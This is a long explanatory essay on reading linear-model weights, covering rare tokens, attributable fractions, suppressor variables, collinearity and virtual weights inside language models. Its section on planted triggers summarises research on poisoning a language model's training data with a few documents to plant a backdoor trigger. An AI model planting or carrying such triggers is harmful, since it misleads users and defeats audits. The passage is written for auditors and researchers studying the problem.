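Standardising before training also changes the weights. R's standard deviation is 0.0173, so dividing by it makes R's value about 58 times as large when R is present. As with tf-idf, a penalty restrains a token less when its value is larger. Ignoring the shift that makes each feature's average zero, an L2 penalty with λ = 1 would restrain R only as much as λ = 0.0003 does without standardising. One occurrence of R would then add 7.2 to the score instead of 0.88. An analyst who only wants to compare the features of an existing model should therefore standardise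 the weights after training.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* assesses reliability with knockoffs, a method for limiting the false discovery rate (the expected share of chance findings among the features an analyst reports). A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but gives no extra information about the label. An analyst accepts a feature only if it beats its copy by a large enough margin. This addresses the problem of using a fixed threshold of 1.96 to test thousands of features, but it doesn't estimate how much influence the accepted features have.

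### Reading a list of weights

In practice, a reader can get most of the benefit of both corrections from a few extra columns next to the weights:

1. Convert every weight to a per-occurrence effect. If the analyst standardised the features before training, divide each weight by the feature's standard deviation. With tf-idf, multiply the weight by the token's usual value when it is present.
2. Add the number of training documents that contain the token and how many have each label. Treat a weight based on "3 out of 3" as unknown, whatever its standard error or bootstrap interval.
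3. Name the dataset of interest and add the token's activation frequency in it, which may differ greatly from its frequency in training.
4. Choose a measure that fits the question. To explain one prediction, list the contributions to that document. Use 2p(1 − p)|w| for the typical effect on scores, the standardised weight for their spread, and the change in loss on new documents for predictive value.
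5. Keep a separate list of rare tokens with large weights. They will be near the bottom of most rankings by influence, but each can still decide the prediction for a document that contains it.

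## When a rare feature with a large weight is the one that matters

Ranking tokens by influence, which for R means multiplying its weight of 4.24 by its frequency of 0.0003, puts R near the bottom of the list. A defender of linear models can object that this hides what some readers most need to know. Even if R occurred in only one document in a million, it would still multiply the odds of a positive label by 69 in that document. An auditor usually wants to know what a model could do in such unusual circumstances, and the ranking doesn't show that.

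### Relative risk and attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have long used separate numbers for these two questions. The relative risk, RR, is the risk of a disease among people exposed to some factor divided by the risk among everyone else. The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases that are due to the factor. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, trace the usual formula to Levin, who introduced it in 1953:

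attributable fraction = p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of the population exposed to the factor. The formula counts excess cases, those above the number we would expect if exposed people had the same risk as everyone else. Suppose a country has a million people, and the disease affects 1 in 1,000 of those who are unexposed.

| | Rare, strong factor | Common, weak factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
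| Relative risk | 20 | 1.5 |
| Share of people exposed | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Cases among exposed people | 20 | 600 |
| Excess cases | 19 | 200 |
| All cases in the population | 1,019 | 1,200 |
| Attributable fraction | 1.9% | 16.7% |

A health ministry with money for one campaign has reason to start with the common factor, which causes about ten times as many excess cases. But someone exposed to the rare factor has much more to worry about than someone exposed to the common one.

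The relative risk corresponds to a weight. For a rare disease it is close to the odds ratio, which is e^w in a logistic regression, so the two factors would have weights of about 3.0 and 0.41. The attributable fraction corresponds to dataset-level influence, as p|w| does, but the common factor's attributable fraction is only 9 times the rare factor's, while its p|w| is 54 times as large. The gap is smaller because the attributable fraction is based on cases rather than average changes in log-odds, and a twentyfold risk produces far more extra cases than its logarithm suggests. An auditor who is counting rare harmful outcomes should therefore be wary of p|w|.

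Real risk factors can also have equal weights but account for different shares of disease. Rückinger and colleagues studied 2,217 Americans aged 40 and over, and found that diabetes and hypertension each multiplied the odds of cardiovascular disease by 1.9 after adjustment for other factors. But 57 per cent of the group had hypertension and only 16 per cent had diabetes. The attributable fraction, which is the share of cases attributed to a factor, was 15.7 per cent for hypertension and 5.4 per cent for diabetes.

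Inherited variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 are a more extreme case. *Investigation of monogenic causes of familial breast cancer* estimates that they account for 1.5 per cent of breast cancer in Australia, compared with 8.1 per cent for a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many common variants. Yet *Population-based estimates of breast cancer risk for carriers of pathogenic variants* puts the odds ratio for a harmful BRCA1 variant at 5.3. A sensible doctor would therefore take a carrier's test result seriously, even though most breast cancer has other causes.

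In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, Rose distinguishes the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. He thinks preventing disease in high-risk people and reducing a whole population's exposure don't usually compete, though he gives priority to the causes of the rate. He adds that if everyone in a population is exposed to a necessary cause, comparing its sick and healthy members will not reveal that cause. Similarly, comparing documents will not reveal the effect of a word that occurs in all of them.

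Measures based on variance can also mislead by making an important feature look minor. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper, describes a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and employment level explained only 7 per cent of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths. Most smokers did not die of the disease, but 95 per cent of the people who died of it were smokers.

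One weakness of the attributable fraction is that it rises when researchers define exposure more broadly, as Levine (2007) notes in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*. If they counted being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, they could report a fraction of 100 per cent and learn nothing about what causes the disease. Similarly, an analyst could merge "unwatchable", "dull" and "bad" into one feature for negative words. This feature would have more influence than "unwatchable" alone but would tell us less about how the model uses that word.

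### Explaining one decision

If a document contains R, R adds 4.24 to its score, no matter how many other documents contain R. This can explain why the model called that document positive. If the total score is 1.5, the score without R would be −2.74, and the model would have called the document negative.

Correcting for frequency makes almost no difference here. R's SHAP value in this document is 4.239, while the very common word "film" from the earlier example would get 0.05. A rare word distinguishes a document from the average one more than a common word does, so rarity makes R slightly more prominent in the explanation.

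In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested which explanations would most help people whom a lender had turned down. They compared two versions of SHAP. The interventional version changes one feature without changing the others. For a linear model, this gives the SHAP values used above. The observational version accounts for correlations between features, so it can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. In one of their examples, it gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that didn't include it.

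The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by one version of SHAP, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from interventional SHAP. Real applicants can't set their age to the average, and the test wasn't about rare features, but the result supports the defender's point that an explanation of a model's decision should follow what the model computes.

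Courts face a similar question about individuals. As Greenland and Robins (1988) describe in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, a court may want to know how likely it is that an exposure caused one person's illness, and people have read an attributable fraction as the answer. The population figure of 1.9 per cent would be badly wrong for someone exposed to the rare factor, since 19 of the 20 cases among exposed people are excess cases. Even 95 per cent need not be right, because an exposure can play a part in more cases than the excess, a point for which Levine cites Greenland and Robins. A linear model avoids this difficulty because we can subtract a feature's contribution and see whether the decision changes.

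### When a rare word becomes common

Rückinger and colleagues warn that an attributable fraction from one population may not apply to another, because risk factors vary in prevalence. If the rare factor in the table kept its relative risk of 20 but affected 1.05 per cent of people instead of 0.1 per cent, it would account for 16.7 per cent of cases, the same as the common factor. If it affected 10 per cent of people, it would account for 66 per cent of cases.

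The same thing can happen to a text model after training. Suppose a manufacturer uses logistic regression to identify urgent customer messages. A typical message has a score of −2, which is a 12 per cent probability of being urgent. The word "recall" occurred in 3 of the 10,000 training messages, all urgent, and has a weight of 4.24, the same as R. Then the company recalls a product, and a fifth of new messages contain the word. An otherwise typical message containing "recall" now has a score of 2.24, which is a 90 per cent probability of being urgent, even if the customer only wants to know whether their product is affected.

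The average contribution of "recall" is now 0.85 instead of 0.0013. Anyone with the weights could have calculated this on the day of the announcement by multiplying the word's weight, 4.24, by its new frequency. Someone with only a list of the twenty most influential words would have had no warning, because "recall" wouldn't have been on it.

People can also change a word's frequency on purpose. If a spam filter has a large negative weight on a rare word, a spammer who discovers this can add the word to every message.

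### Planted and accidental triggers

An attacker who can add documents to the training data may be able to give a rare word a large weight. Researchers call this poisoning. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears.

The strongest evidence that a few documents can be enough concerns neural networks, not linear models. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, then the largest study of poisoning during a language model's initial training. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and variations in the amount of clean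 text.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. They tested this on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, by measuring perplexity, which is higher when the tokens in a text are more improbable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

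| Poisoned documents | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | No reliable backdoor at any model size |
| 250 | Backdoor at all four sizes |
| 500 | Backdoor at all four sizes |

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

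The backdoors in the study produce gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic says in its own summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

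For the defender, the study shows that an extremely rare input can have a drastic effect. Any average over ordinary text would miss the trigger, because ordinary text doesn't contain it. But it doesn't show that reading weights would expose a backdoor, since a neural network has no single weight for the trigger phrase.

A linear model does have such a weight if the trigger is one of its features. The size of the whole collection doesn't appear in the simplified equation for R, k − nσ(w) = λw. With λ = 1, a token planted in 250 positive documents would therefore get a weight of about 4.1 whether the collection had 10,000 documents or 10 billion. This holds if training sums the loss over all documents. If it averages the loss instead, the same λ shrinks the weight more in a larger collection. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold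 and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain conditions a single added training example can plant a trigger in a linear model, in some cases without changing its behaviour on clean inputs.

Triggers can also arise by accident. If three positive reviews all came from one website and contain its name, the name can become a token like R, raising the score of any review that mentions the site. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) studies such accidental associations. Its theoretical analysis uses linear regression, where it is easier to see the effects of the misleading examples' frequency and the misleading feature's strength.

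An auditor may struggle to find a planted token by looking through the weights, because thousands of harmless rare words can also have occurred under only one label. But the auditor can still use the weights to put a guaranteed limit on how much a planted token could raise the score, which averages over past documents can't provide. If each feature records only whether a token is present, adding one token can't raise the score by more than the largest positive weight. If that weight is 4.24, adding one word can't turn a document positive whose score is below −4.24 (a probability of about 1.4 per cent). For two added words, the limit is the sum of the two largest weights.

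### The sceptic's answer

A sceptic can accept all three cases and still object to inferring from R's weight that the next document containing R is likely to be positive. The model will add 4.24 to that document's score, and from R alone it gives a 98.6 per cent probability that the document is positive. But a standard 95 per cent confidence interval, based on three positive documents out of three, is 29 to 100 per cent.

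Estimates for rare factors are imprecise even in much larger medical studies. The BRCA1 odds ratio of 5.3 comes from a comparison of 1,464 women with breast cancer and more than 7,000 without it, yet its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.1 to 16.2. For PALB2, another gene linked to breast cancer, the estimate is 4.3 and the interval runs from 1.0 to 17.0. Doctors can draw on other studies of these genes, but an analyst with a token like R often has only the three documents.

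Chen and colleagues found that even an exact explanation of a model can mislead people about the process that produced the data. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a sparse linear model and ranked the genes by each version of SHAP. The observational version, which had been less useful to loan applicants, found more of the 40 genes. They conclude that the right method depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or the process behind the data.

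The defender and the sceptic have little to disagree about once they agree on the question. Both can accept that R adds 4.24 whenever it occurs and can decide a document's label, that it had almost no influence on the original collection, and that three documents are weak evidence of what R means. They may still disagree about which of these facts a reader will take from a list headed "most important words".

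They should also agree that R deserves an auditor's attention. A large weight based on very few documents makes the model give confident predictions on little evidence. R is easy to investigate, because the auditor can read all three documents and may find a rare term of praise, a coincidence or text that someone planted.

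## Why correcting for frequency does not cure correlated features

A linear model's weight on a word can mislead even when the word occurs in nearly every document and the collection is large enough to estimate the weight precisely. A reader who sets aside rare tokens like R therefore cannot assume that the remaining weights are trustworthy.

Suppose an analyst scores reviews of the film *Good Will Hunting* by counting words. Reviewers use "good" both as praise and in the film's title. Let s be the number of times a reviewer uses it as praise, and d the number of times they name the film. The model sees only two counts:

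x₁ = count of "good" = s + d

x₂ = count of "hunting" = d

Suppose also that only s shows how favourable a review is, and that people who liked the film name it as often as people who didn't. A reviewer who calls three things good and names the film once uses "good" four times. Another reviewer praises nothing but names the film five times, and so uses "good" five times. Counting "good" alone would rank the second review as more favourable.

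Subtracting the count of "hunting" solves the problem, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The best linear model therefore has a weight of 1 on "good" and −1 on "hunting". Someone reading the weights would think "hunting" signals a bad review as strongly as "good" signals a good one, but "hunting" is equally common in both. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the label and gets a weight because it cancels noise in another feature.

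The corrections for frequency don't help here. "Hunting" occurs in nearly every review, and if s and d vary equally, its standardised weight is 71 per cent as large as that of "good". Collecting more reviews would only make the estimate of −1 more certain. The analyst also hasn't left out a relevant feature, which is the problem in Lipton's vaccination example.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a medical example. A model that detects epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain may work best if it also uses a noise probe from an unaffected region. A doctor reading the weights could conclude that the disease involves both regions.

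### Extracting a signal and locating it

Haufe and colleagues (2014) explained the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A model that predicts a signal from measurements works backwards, from effects to their source. Its weights are instructions for extracting the signal, and these include cancelling whatever noise is mixed in with it. To find out which measurements contain the signal, we need a forward model, which describes how the signal produces the measurements:

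x = As + ε

Here s is the signal (or several signals), ε is noise, and each column of A is an activation pattern, which gives the strength of one signal in every measurement. Haufe and colleagues showed how to calculate the patterns from the weights:

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

W contains the weights, Σₓ the covariances between the features, and Σₛ the covariances between the model's outputs. With a single output, the pattern value for feature j is its covariance with the model's score, divided by the score's variance.

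In the film example, the score is s. The covariance of the count of "good" with s is the variance of s, so "good" has a pattern value of 1, the same as its weight. The count of "hunting" is d, which doesn't vary with s, so "hunting" has a pattern value of 0, although its weight is −1.

This conversion requires the measurements to be a linear mixture of signal and noise. If a model has several outputs that are correlated with each other, the analyst must multiply the weights by Σₓ and also include the last term of the formula. The suppressor disappears completely only if the model cancels the noise completely. Gjølbye and colleagues say this happens in linear discriminant analysis, a classifier built from class averages and covariances, when there is no penalty on the weights.

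With a penalty, the pattern value of an irrelevant word may not be zero. Suppose regularisation leaves "good" with a weight of 1 but shrinks the weight on "hunting" to −0.5. The score is then s + 0.5d, which still includes half the title mentions. If s and d have equal variance, the pattern value for "hunting" is 0.4. We cannot tell from either its negative weight or its positive pattern value that the word is unrelated to the quality of the review.

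Patterns are easy to calculate for text. If a feature records only whether a token is present, its covariance with the score is

p(1 − p) × (average score with the token − average score without it)

so an analyst can compare the average scores of documents with and without each word. But this comparison can also pick out words the model ignores. If "masterpiece" has a weight of zero but mostly occurs in reviews that use "good" as praise, its pattern value is positive. Deleting it from a review would change nothing. A pattern therefore can't replace the weights for someone who wants to know how the model would respond to an edited document.

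### How much credit a suppressor gets

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular explanation methods do with a slightly more general example. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is the label plus noise with standard deviation t₁. The second is only noise, with standard deviation t₂, and the two noises have a correlation of c. In the best possible classifier, the weights satisfy

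w₂/w₁ = −c × t₁/t₂

The suppressor therefore gets a weight whenever the noises are correlated at all. In one illustration, with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. Using the suppressor raises the best classifier's accuracy from about 87 per cent with the informative feature alone to about 97 per cent with both.

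Wilming and colleagues note that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's. This partly reflects the choice of units, since halving t₂ doubles the weight. If we standardise both features, the ratio in this example can't exceed c, and it is 0.53 with the variances above. The suppressor then looks less important, but still far from irrelevant.

Measures based on prediction error also give the suppressor some importance. With the same numbers, setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the squared error by about a quarter as much as setting the informative feature's weight to zero. Shuffling gives nearly the same ratio. Activation patterns give the suppressor exactly zero, as do a few other methods that account for how the features vary together.

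Whether the error-based measures are wrong depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues tentatively count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that definition, a suppressor can't be important, even if it improves the predictions. This definition suits a scientist who wants to know which brain region is diseased. A hospital deciding which sensors to keep should use the error-based measures, because discarding the noise probe would make the diagnoses worse.

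### Similar features with opposite weights

Perfect suppressors are probably uncommon in real data, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge. A more familiar problem is multicollinearity, in which some features are nearly predictable from others. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* examines it in two physics datasets. The first covers 21,263 superconducting materials, and the task is to predict the temperature below which each loses its electrical resistance. Its 81 features are mostly summaries of the chemical elements in the material, such as the mean and the geometric mean of their atomic masses. The second covers 40,000 simulated particles in a glass-forming liquid, and the task is to use 60 features of each particle's surroundings to predict how far it will move.

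The researchers first drew 500 small training samples, each with ten examples per feature, and fitted an unpenalised linear regression to each. Many weights were unreliable, varying between samples by as much as their average size or more. With 200 examples per feature, the weights were much more stable and the models predicted about as well on new data as on the training data, explaining roughly 74 per cent of the variance.

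The stable weights still alternated in sign between similar features. The mean and geometric mean of atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate in the same direction with the critical temperature, but their weights had opposite signs. Collecting more data had made these weights more precise but had not removed the puzzling difference in sign.

A calculation with two standardised features shows how this happens. If their correlation with each other is r, and their correlations with the target are R₁ and R₂, the best weights are

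w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂)/(1 − r²)

w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁)/(1 − r²)

When r is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero, so a tiny difference between R₁ and R₂ becomes a large difference between the weights. Suppose r = 0.99. If both features have a correlation of 0.51 with the target, both get a weight of 0.26. If the correlations are 0.52 and 0.50 instead, the weights are 1.26 and −0.74. In the special case where R₂ is zero, the second feature is called a suppressor.

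Predictions hardly depend on how the model divides the weight between two strongly correlated features. Adding 0.5 to one weight and subtracting 0.5 from the other raises the average squared error by only 0.5 per cent of the target's variance, because the two changes nearly cancel in every example.

The usual warning sign is a high variance inflation factor. To calculate the factor, an analyst predicts one feature from all the others and finds R², the share of its variance they explain. The factor is 1/(1 − R²), and many statisticians worry when it exceeds 10. For the weighted mean of atomic radius in the superconductor data it was around 10,000, so the other features explained about 99.99 per cent of that feature's variance. The feature also had one of the largest weights in the model. A factor of 10,000 makes the standard error 100 times as large as it would be without the correlation,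 and an analyst would need 10,000 times as much data to compensate.

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, helps with both problems. The study proves that a penalty of α reduces its version of the inflation factor to at most 1/(4α) when the features are standardised. In the two physics datasets, a penalty of 0.1 kept the predictions accurate, made the weights more stable and removed most of the alternating signs. But it doesn't reveal a true set of weights that was there all along. In the two-feature example, the weights depend heavily on the penalty:

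| Penalty α | First weight | Second weight | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.26 | −0.74 | 28.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | −0.25 | 27.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 26.4% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 23.3% |

The second feature's influence changes from negative to positive, while the share of variance explained falls by less than two percentage points. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to each feature's own correlation with the target, so their signs unsurprisingly start to look sensible. The researchers conclude that there is no fundamental reason to choose one value of α for interpretation and suggest selecting fewer features instead.

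They also assume that physically similar features should have similar weights, which may not hold. The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means of a set of atomic masses grows as the masses become more uneven. A model that gives the two means weights of opposite sign may be using that unevenness, just as the film model uses the difference between "good" and "hunting". If so, the mistake is in reading each weight separately.

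### Words that occur together

Many text features are exact duplicates, at least in the training data. An L2 penalty splits the weight equally between duplicates such as "Hong" and "Kong", but an L1 penalty does not determine the split. If the two weights must sum to 4, the L1 penalty is 4 for weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3. It rules out 7 and −3 because the penalty for that pair is 10.

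Which word gets the weight can then depend on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary. A common fitting method adjusts one weight at a time, starting from zero. If it adjusts "Hong" first, "Hong" gets all the weight, and changing the weight on "Kong" then brings no benefit. If the vocabulary were in reverse order, "Kong" would get all the weight. Someone reading the results could conclude that one of the words is a strong signal and the other is useless.

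Equal splitting can mislead too, because it makes phrases look weaker than single words. If the four words of a name always occur together, each gets about a quarter of the weight the whole name would get as one feature. Multiplying the weights by frequency can't correct this or show which word matters, since all four words have the same frequency.

Rare words are much harder to separate than common ones. Suppose each word of a pair appears in 90 per cent of the documents that contain the other. If the first word is in 300 documents, about 30 of them will lack the second, and the model can use those to tell the words apart. If the first word is in only three documents, there is a 73 per cent chance that all three contain both words.

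The problem is worst for words that occur only once. The earlier Zipf example has 25,000 of them, an average of 2.5 per document in a collection of 10,000. Those that occur in the same document are duplicate features, so an L2 penalty gives them identical weights, even if one is an insult and another is a misspelt place name.

A duplicate also changes the weight of the original. With an L2 penalty of λ = 1, R had a weight of 0.88 when fitted alone. If another token occurs in exactly the same three documents and we fit both together, each gets a weight of 0.65, even though R's frequency and its relation to the label have not changed.

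### Can we remove the correlations first?

An analyst could try to avoid the problem by removing correlations between features before training. Whitening does this by replacing the original features with uncorrelated mixtures of them that have equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five transformations of this kind with 16 explanation methods. The models had to distinguish a T shape from an L shape in artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The study used four versions of this task, one of them linear, and three kinds of model, including logistic regression.

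Because the researchers had drawn the shapes themselves, they knew which pixels an explanation should highlight. They blurred some of the backgrounds, so that neighbouring pixels were correlated and a model could use pixels outside a shape to cancel noise inside it. Explanations were less accurate on these backgrounds. Three of the transformations restored average accuracy almost to its level on uncorrelated backgrounds, but the benefit varied by explanation method and model.

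The mathematics gave nearly the opposite ranking. In Wilming's two-feature problem, those three transformations all left the suppressor with a nonzero weight. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others can't predict, reduced it to zero. But on the images, it was among the least effective methods. Clark and colleagues explain that its success doesn't carry over to problems with more features.

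In the film example, the part of the "good" count that "hunting" can't predict is s, apart from a constant. The new model has a weight of 1 on this part and 0 on the other feature, which looks like the right answer. But even with two features, calculating this part still requires subtracting the "hunting" count. The suppressor has moved from the list of weights into the definition of a feature, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

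Gjølbye and colleagues transform the explanation instead of the data. Their method, PatternLocal, extends activation patterns to neural networks. It fits a linear model that approximates the network near one input, then converts its weights into a pattern using training examples similar to that input. In a small artificial problem with a known suppressor, three standard methods gave the suppressor substantial importance and PatternLocal gave it almost none.

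PatternLocal's results on images were less consistent. On larger versions of the shape images, it clearly beat the other methods in most of the nonlinear tests, but when the shapes could move and the background was blurry, simple edge detectors did as well or better. Another test, on brain scans with artificial lesions, used a distance score that is lower when the highlighted areas are closer to the lesions. PatternLocal scored 0.166, and the best method scored 0.101. When only the most strongly highlighted areas were counted, PatternLocal had the best score, 0.102, but on average about 83 per cent of the importance it assigned still fell outside the lesions. Activation patterns are a sound remedy for suppressors in a suitable linear model, but there is less evidence that they work for neural networks.

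### Right about the model, wrong about the world?

The defender's best reply is that none of these weights is wrong, because adding "hunting" to a review does lower the film model's score by 1. The error is treating a fact about the model as a fact about film reviews. Chen and colleagues drew the same distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, where they described interventional SHAP as true to the model and observational SHAP as true to the data.

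For suppressors, this reply is correct. But we can't simply switch to an explanation that is "true to the data" and expect the suppressor to disappear. Wilming and colleagues found that both versions of SHAP give it credit. The film example shows the difference, if we assume that s and d are independent and follow normal distributions with equal variance:

| Review, compared with the average | Interventional: "good" | Interventional: "hunting" | Observational: "good" | Observational: "hunting" |
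| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the film two more times, same praise | +2 | −2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Uses "good" as praise two more times, same title mentions | +2 | 0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

In the second review, observational SHAP gives "hunting" positive credit, although its weight is negative and it occurs an average number of times. It does so because that average count suggests that the extra uses of "good" are praise. This is a reasonable way to divide up the information, but it doesn't answer two simpler questions: how the word affects the score, which the weight shows, and whether the word is more common in favourable reviews, which the activation pattern helps to show.

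The reply is less satisfying for "Hong" and "Kong". Weights of 4 and 0 correctly describe one model and weights of 2 and 2 correctly describe another, but both models give the same score to every document in which the words occur together. The weights differ because of the penalty or the order of the vocabulary. The difference matters when people use the models on reviews of *King Kong*, where "Kong" adds 2 to the score in one model and nothing in the other.

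The weights predict this difference correctly, so they are useful for anticipating how a model will behave on unfamiliar text, but they can't show whether the training data justified that behavior. To find out, an analyst can count the training documents that contain "Kong" without "Hong". If there are none, the data support only the sum of the two weights.

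## What weights inside language models show

Training directly adjusts every weight in an ordinary linear model, even the arbitrary weights on "Hong" and "Kong". Researchers who study language models also read weights, but they calculate many of them after training by multiplying the network's matrices together. Each calculated weight is still a fixed number that describes a linear effect exactly, but it can be large and have almost no effect on what the model does, even if its feature is common.

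### How a neural network gets linear weights

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each component reads this list and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probability that each token comes next, so the last step is essentially a logistic regression with thousands of possible labels.

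Single numbers in the residual stream rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers try to describe the stream with features. The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier are one tool for this. Another is the transcoder, which imitates one of the network's nonlinear blocks. It calculates the activations of many features from the block's input. Nearly all of these activations are zero, and the transcoder predicts the block's output from the few features that are active. Each active feature adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the feature's activation, to the residual stream.

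Suppose feature s adds the direction d, and a later feature t measures the stream along the direction e. The direct effect of s on t is then

activation of s × (d·e)

The virtual weight from s to t is d·e. It is the same on every input, and multiplying it by the activation of s gives the contribution of s to t, just as in a linear model.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used features like these to study an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They mostly traced how features affected each other on one prompt at a time. Virtual weights could give a more general account, because a researcher who understood them would know how two features interact directly in any text. The defender of linear models would recognise this plan to turn an unreadable network into a large table of weights and then read the table.

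### More features than dimensions

The plan runs into the problem of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (the length of the residual stream's list). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on this. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. Measuring one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active.

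Three features in two dimensions show how this works. Each feature has a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A network can remove the two errors with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. But if the first two features both have a value of 1, each measures 0.5.

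The arrangement therefore works well when features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 2 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, the first feature is alone on about 96 per cent of the inputs that contain it, and the network recovers it perfectly on those inputs. The ReLU is essential to this. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU can recover nearly all the variation in both, but a purely linear decoder always loses at least half of it.

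A network that copies these three features through its two dimensions has a virtual weight of 1 from each feature to itself and −0.5 from each feature to the other two. The weights of −0.5 exist because two dimensions have no room for three separate directions. They are interference weights, meaning virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour. Someone who reads them would probably conclude that the features inhibit each other, even though the task was only to copy them.

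*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features are correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that their overlap strengthens the signal. For example, if "Hong" nearly always comes with "Kong", evidence of one is evidence of the other, and a virtual weight between them could be useful.

### A toy model with a known answer

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which virtual weights are interference. Olah and colleagues got round this in July 2025 with a toy model whose task they had chosen themselves. It has to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, and each feature is active on 2 per cent of inputs. In symbols,

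output = ReLU(Ux + b), where U = WᵀW

The matrix W compresses the 100 feature values in x into 20 numbers, and Wᵀ expands those back to 100. U therefore holds 10,000 virtual weights, one from each feature to each feature.

A perfect copier would have 100 weights of 1, from each feature to itself, and 9,900 weights of 0. The toy model can't achieve this because W contains only 2,000 numbers. If all 100 features have directions of length 1, a standard result in geometry implies that the other 9,900 weights have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

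Olah and colleagues identified the real weights by removing a weight and measuring how much the model's loss rose. If the loss stays the same or falls, the weight is interference. They also considered comparing each weight with the value it would have in an uncompressed model. The two definitions can give different results. For instance, if compression has shrunk a useful weight, the comparison would count the missing part as interference, although the weight still helps.

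They then retrained the toy model from a different random starting point. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study of a small language model, had found much the same pattern in the weights from features to next-token scores, which was one reason to suspect interference in real networks.

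In the simplest toy model, looking for large weights could find most of the real ones. In real networks, these overlap in size with interference weights, so no size cut-off separates the two. *Towards Monosemanticity* found this overlap for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Olah and colleagues reproduced it in the toy model by giving the model a more complicated task than copying and compressing 128 features into 16 dimensions.

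In another experiment, they divided 200 features into two sets of 100 and made every input contain two features from the same set, so features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. The ReLU may explain this. When a feature from one set is active, the correct output for every feature in the other set is zero. A negative weight pushes that output below zero and the ReLU changes it back to zero, so the weight adds no error, however large it is.

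Measuring the effect of every weight on the loss is too expensive for a large model, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features would have 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore tested four cheaper ways to guess which weights are real:

- the size of the weight
- expected attribution, the weight's average effect on its target
- target-weighted attribution, which counts the effect more when the target is strongly active
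- frequency, or how often the weight has any effect at all

In this test, a weight counted as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The results looked much more promising when each method was scored by how much of the total effect on the loss its chosen weights accounted for, instead of how many real weights it found. By that measure, missing a real weight that hardly matters is a small mistake. These findings come from an informal note, presented with low confidence, and the models are far simpler than any useful network.

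### Counting when two features are active together

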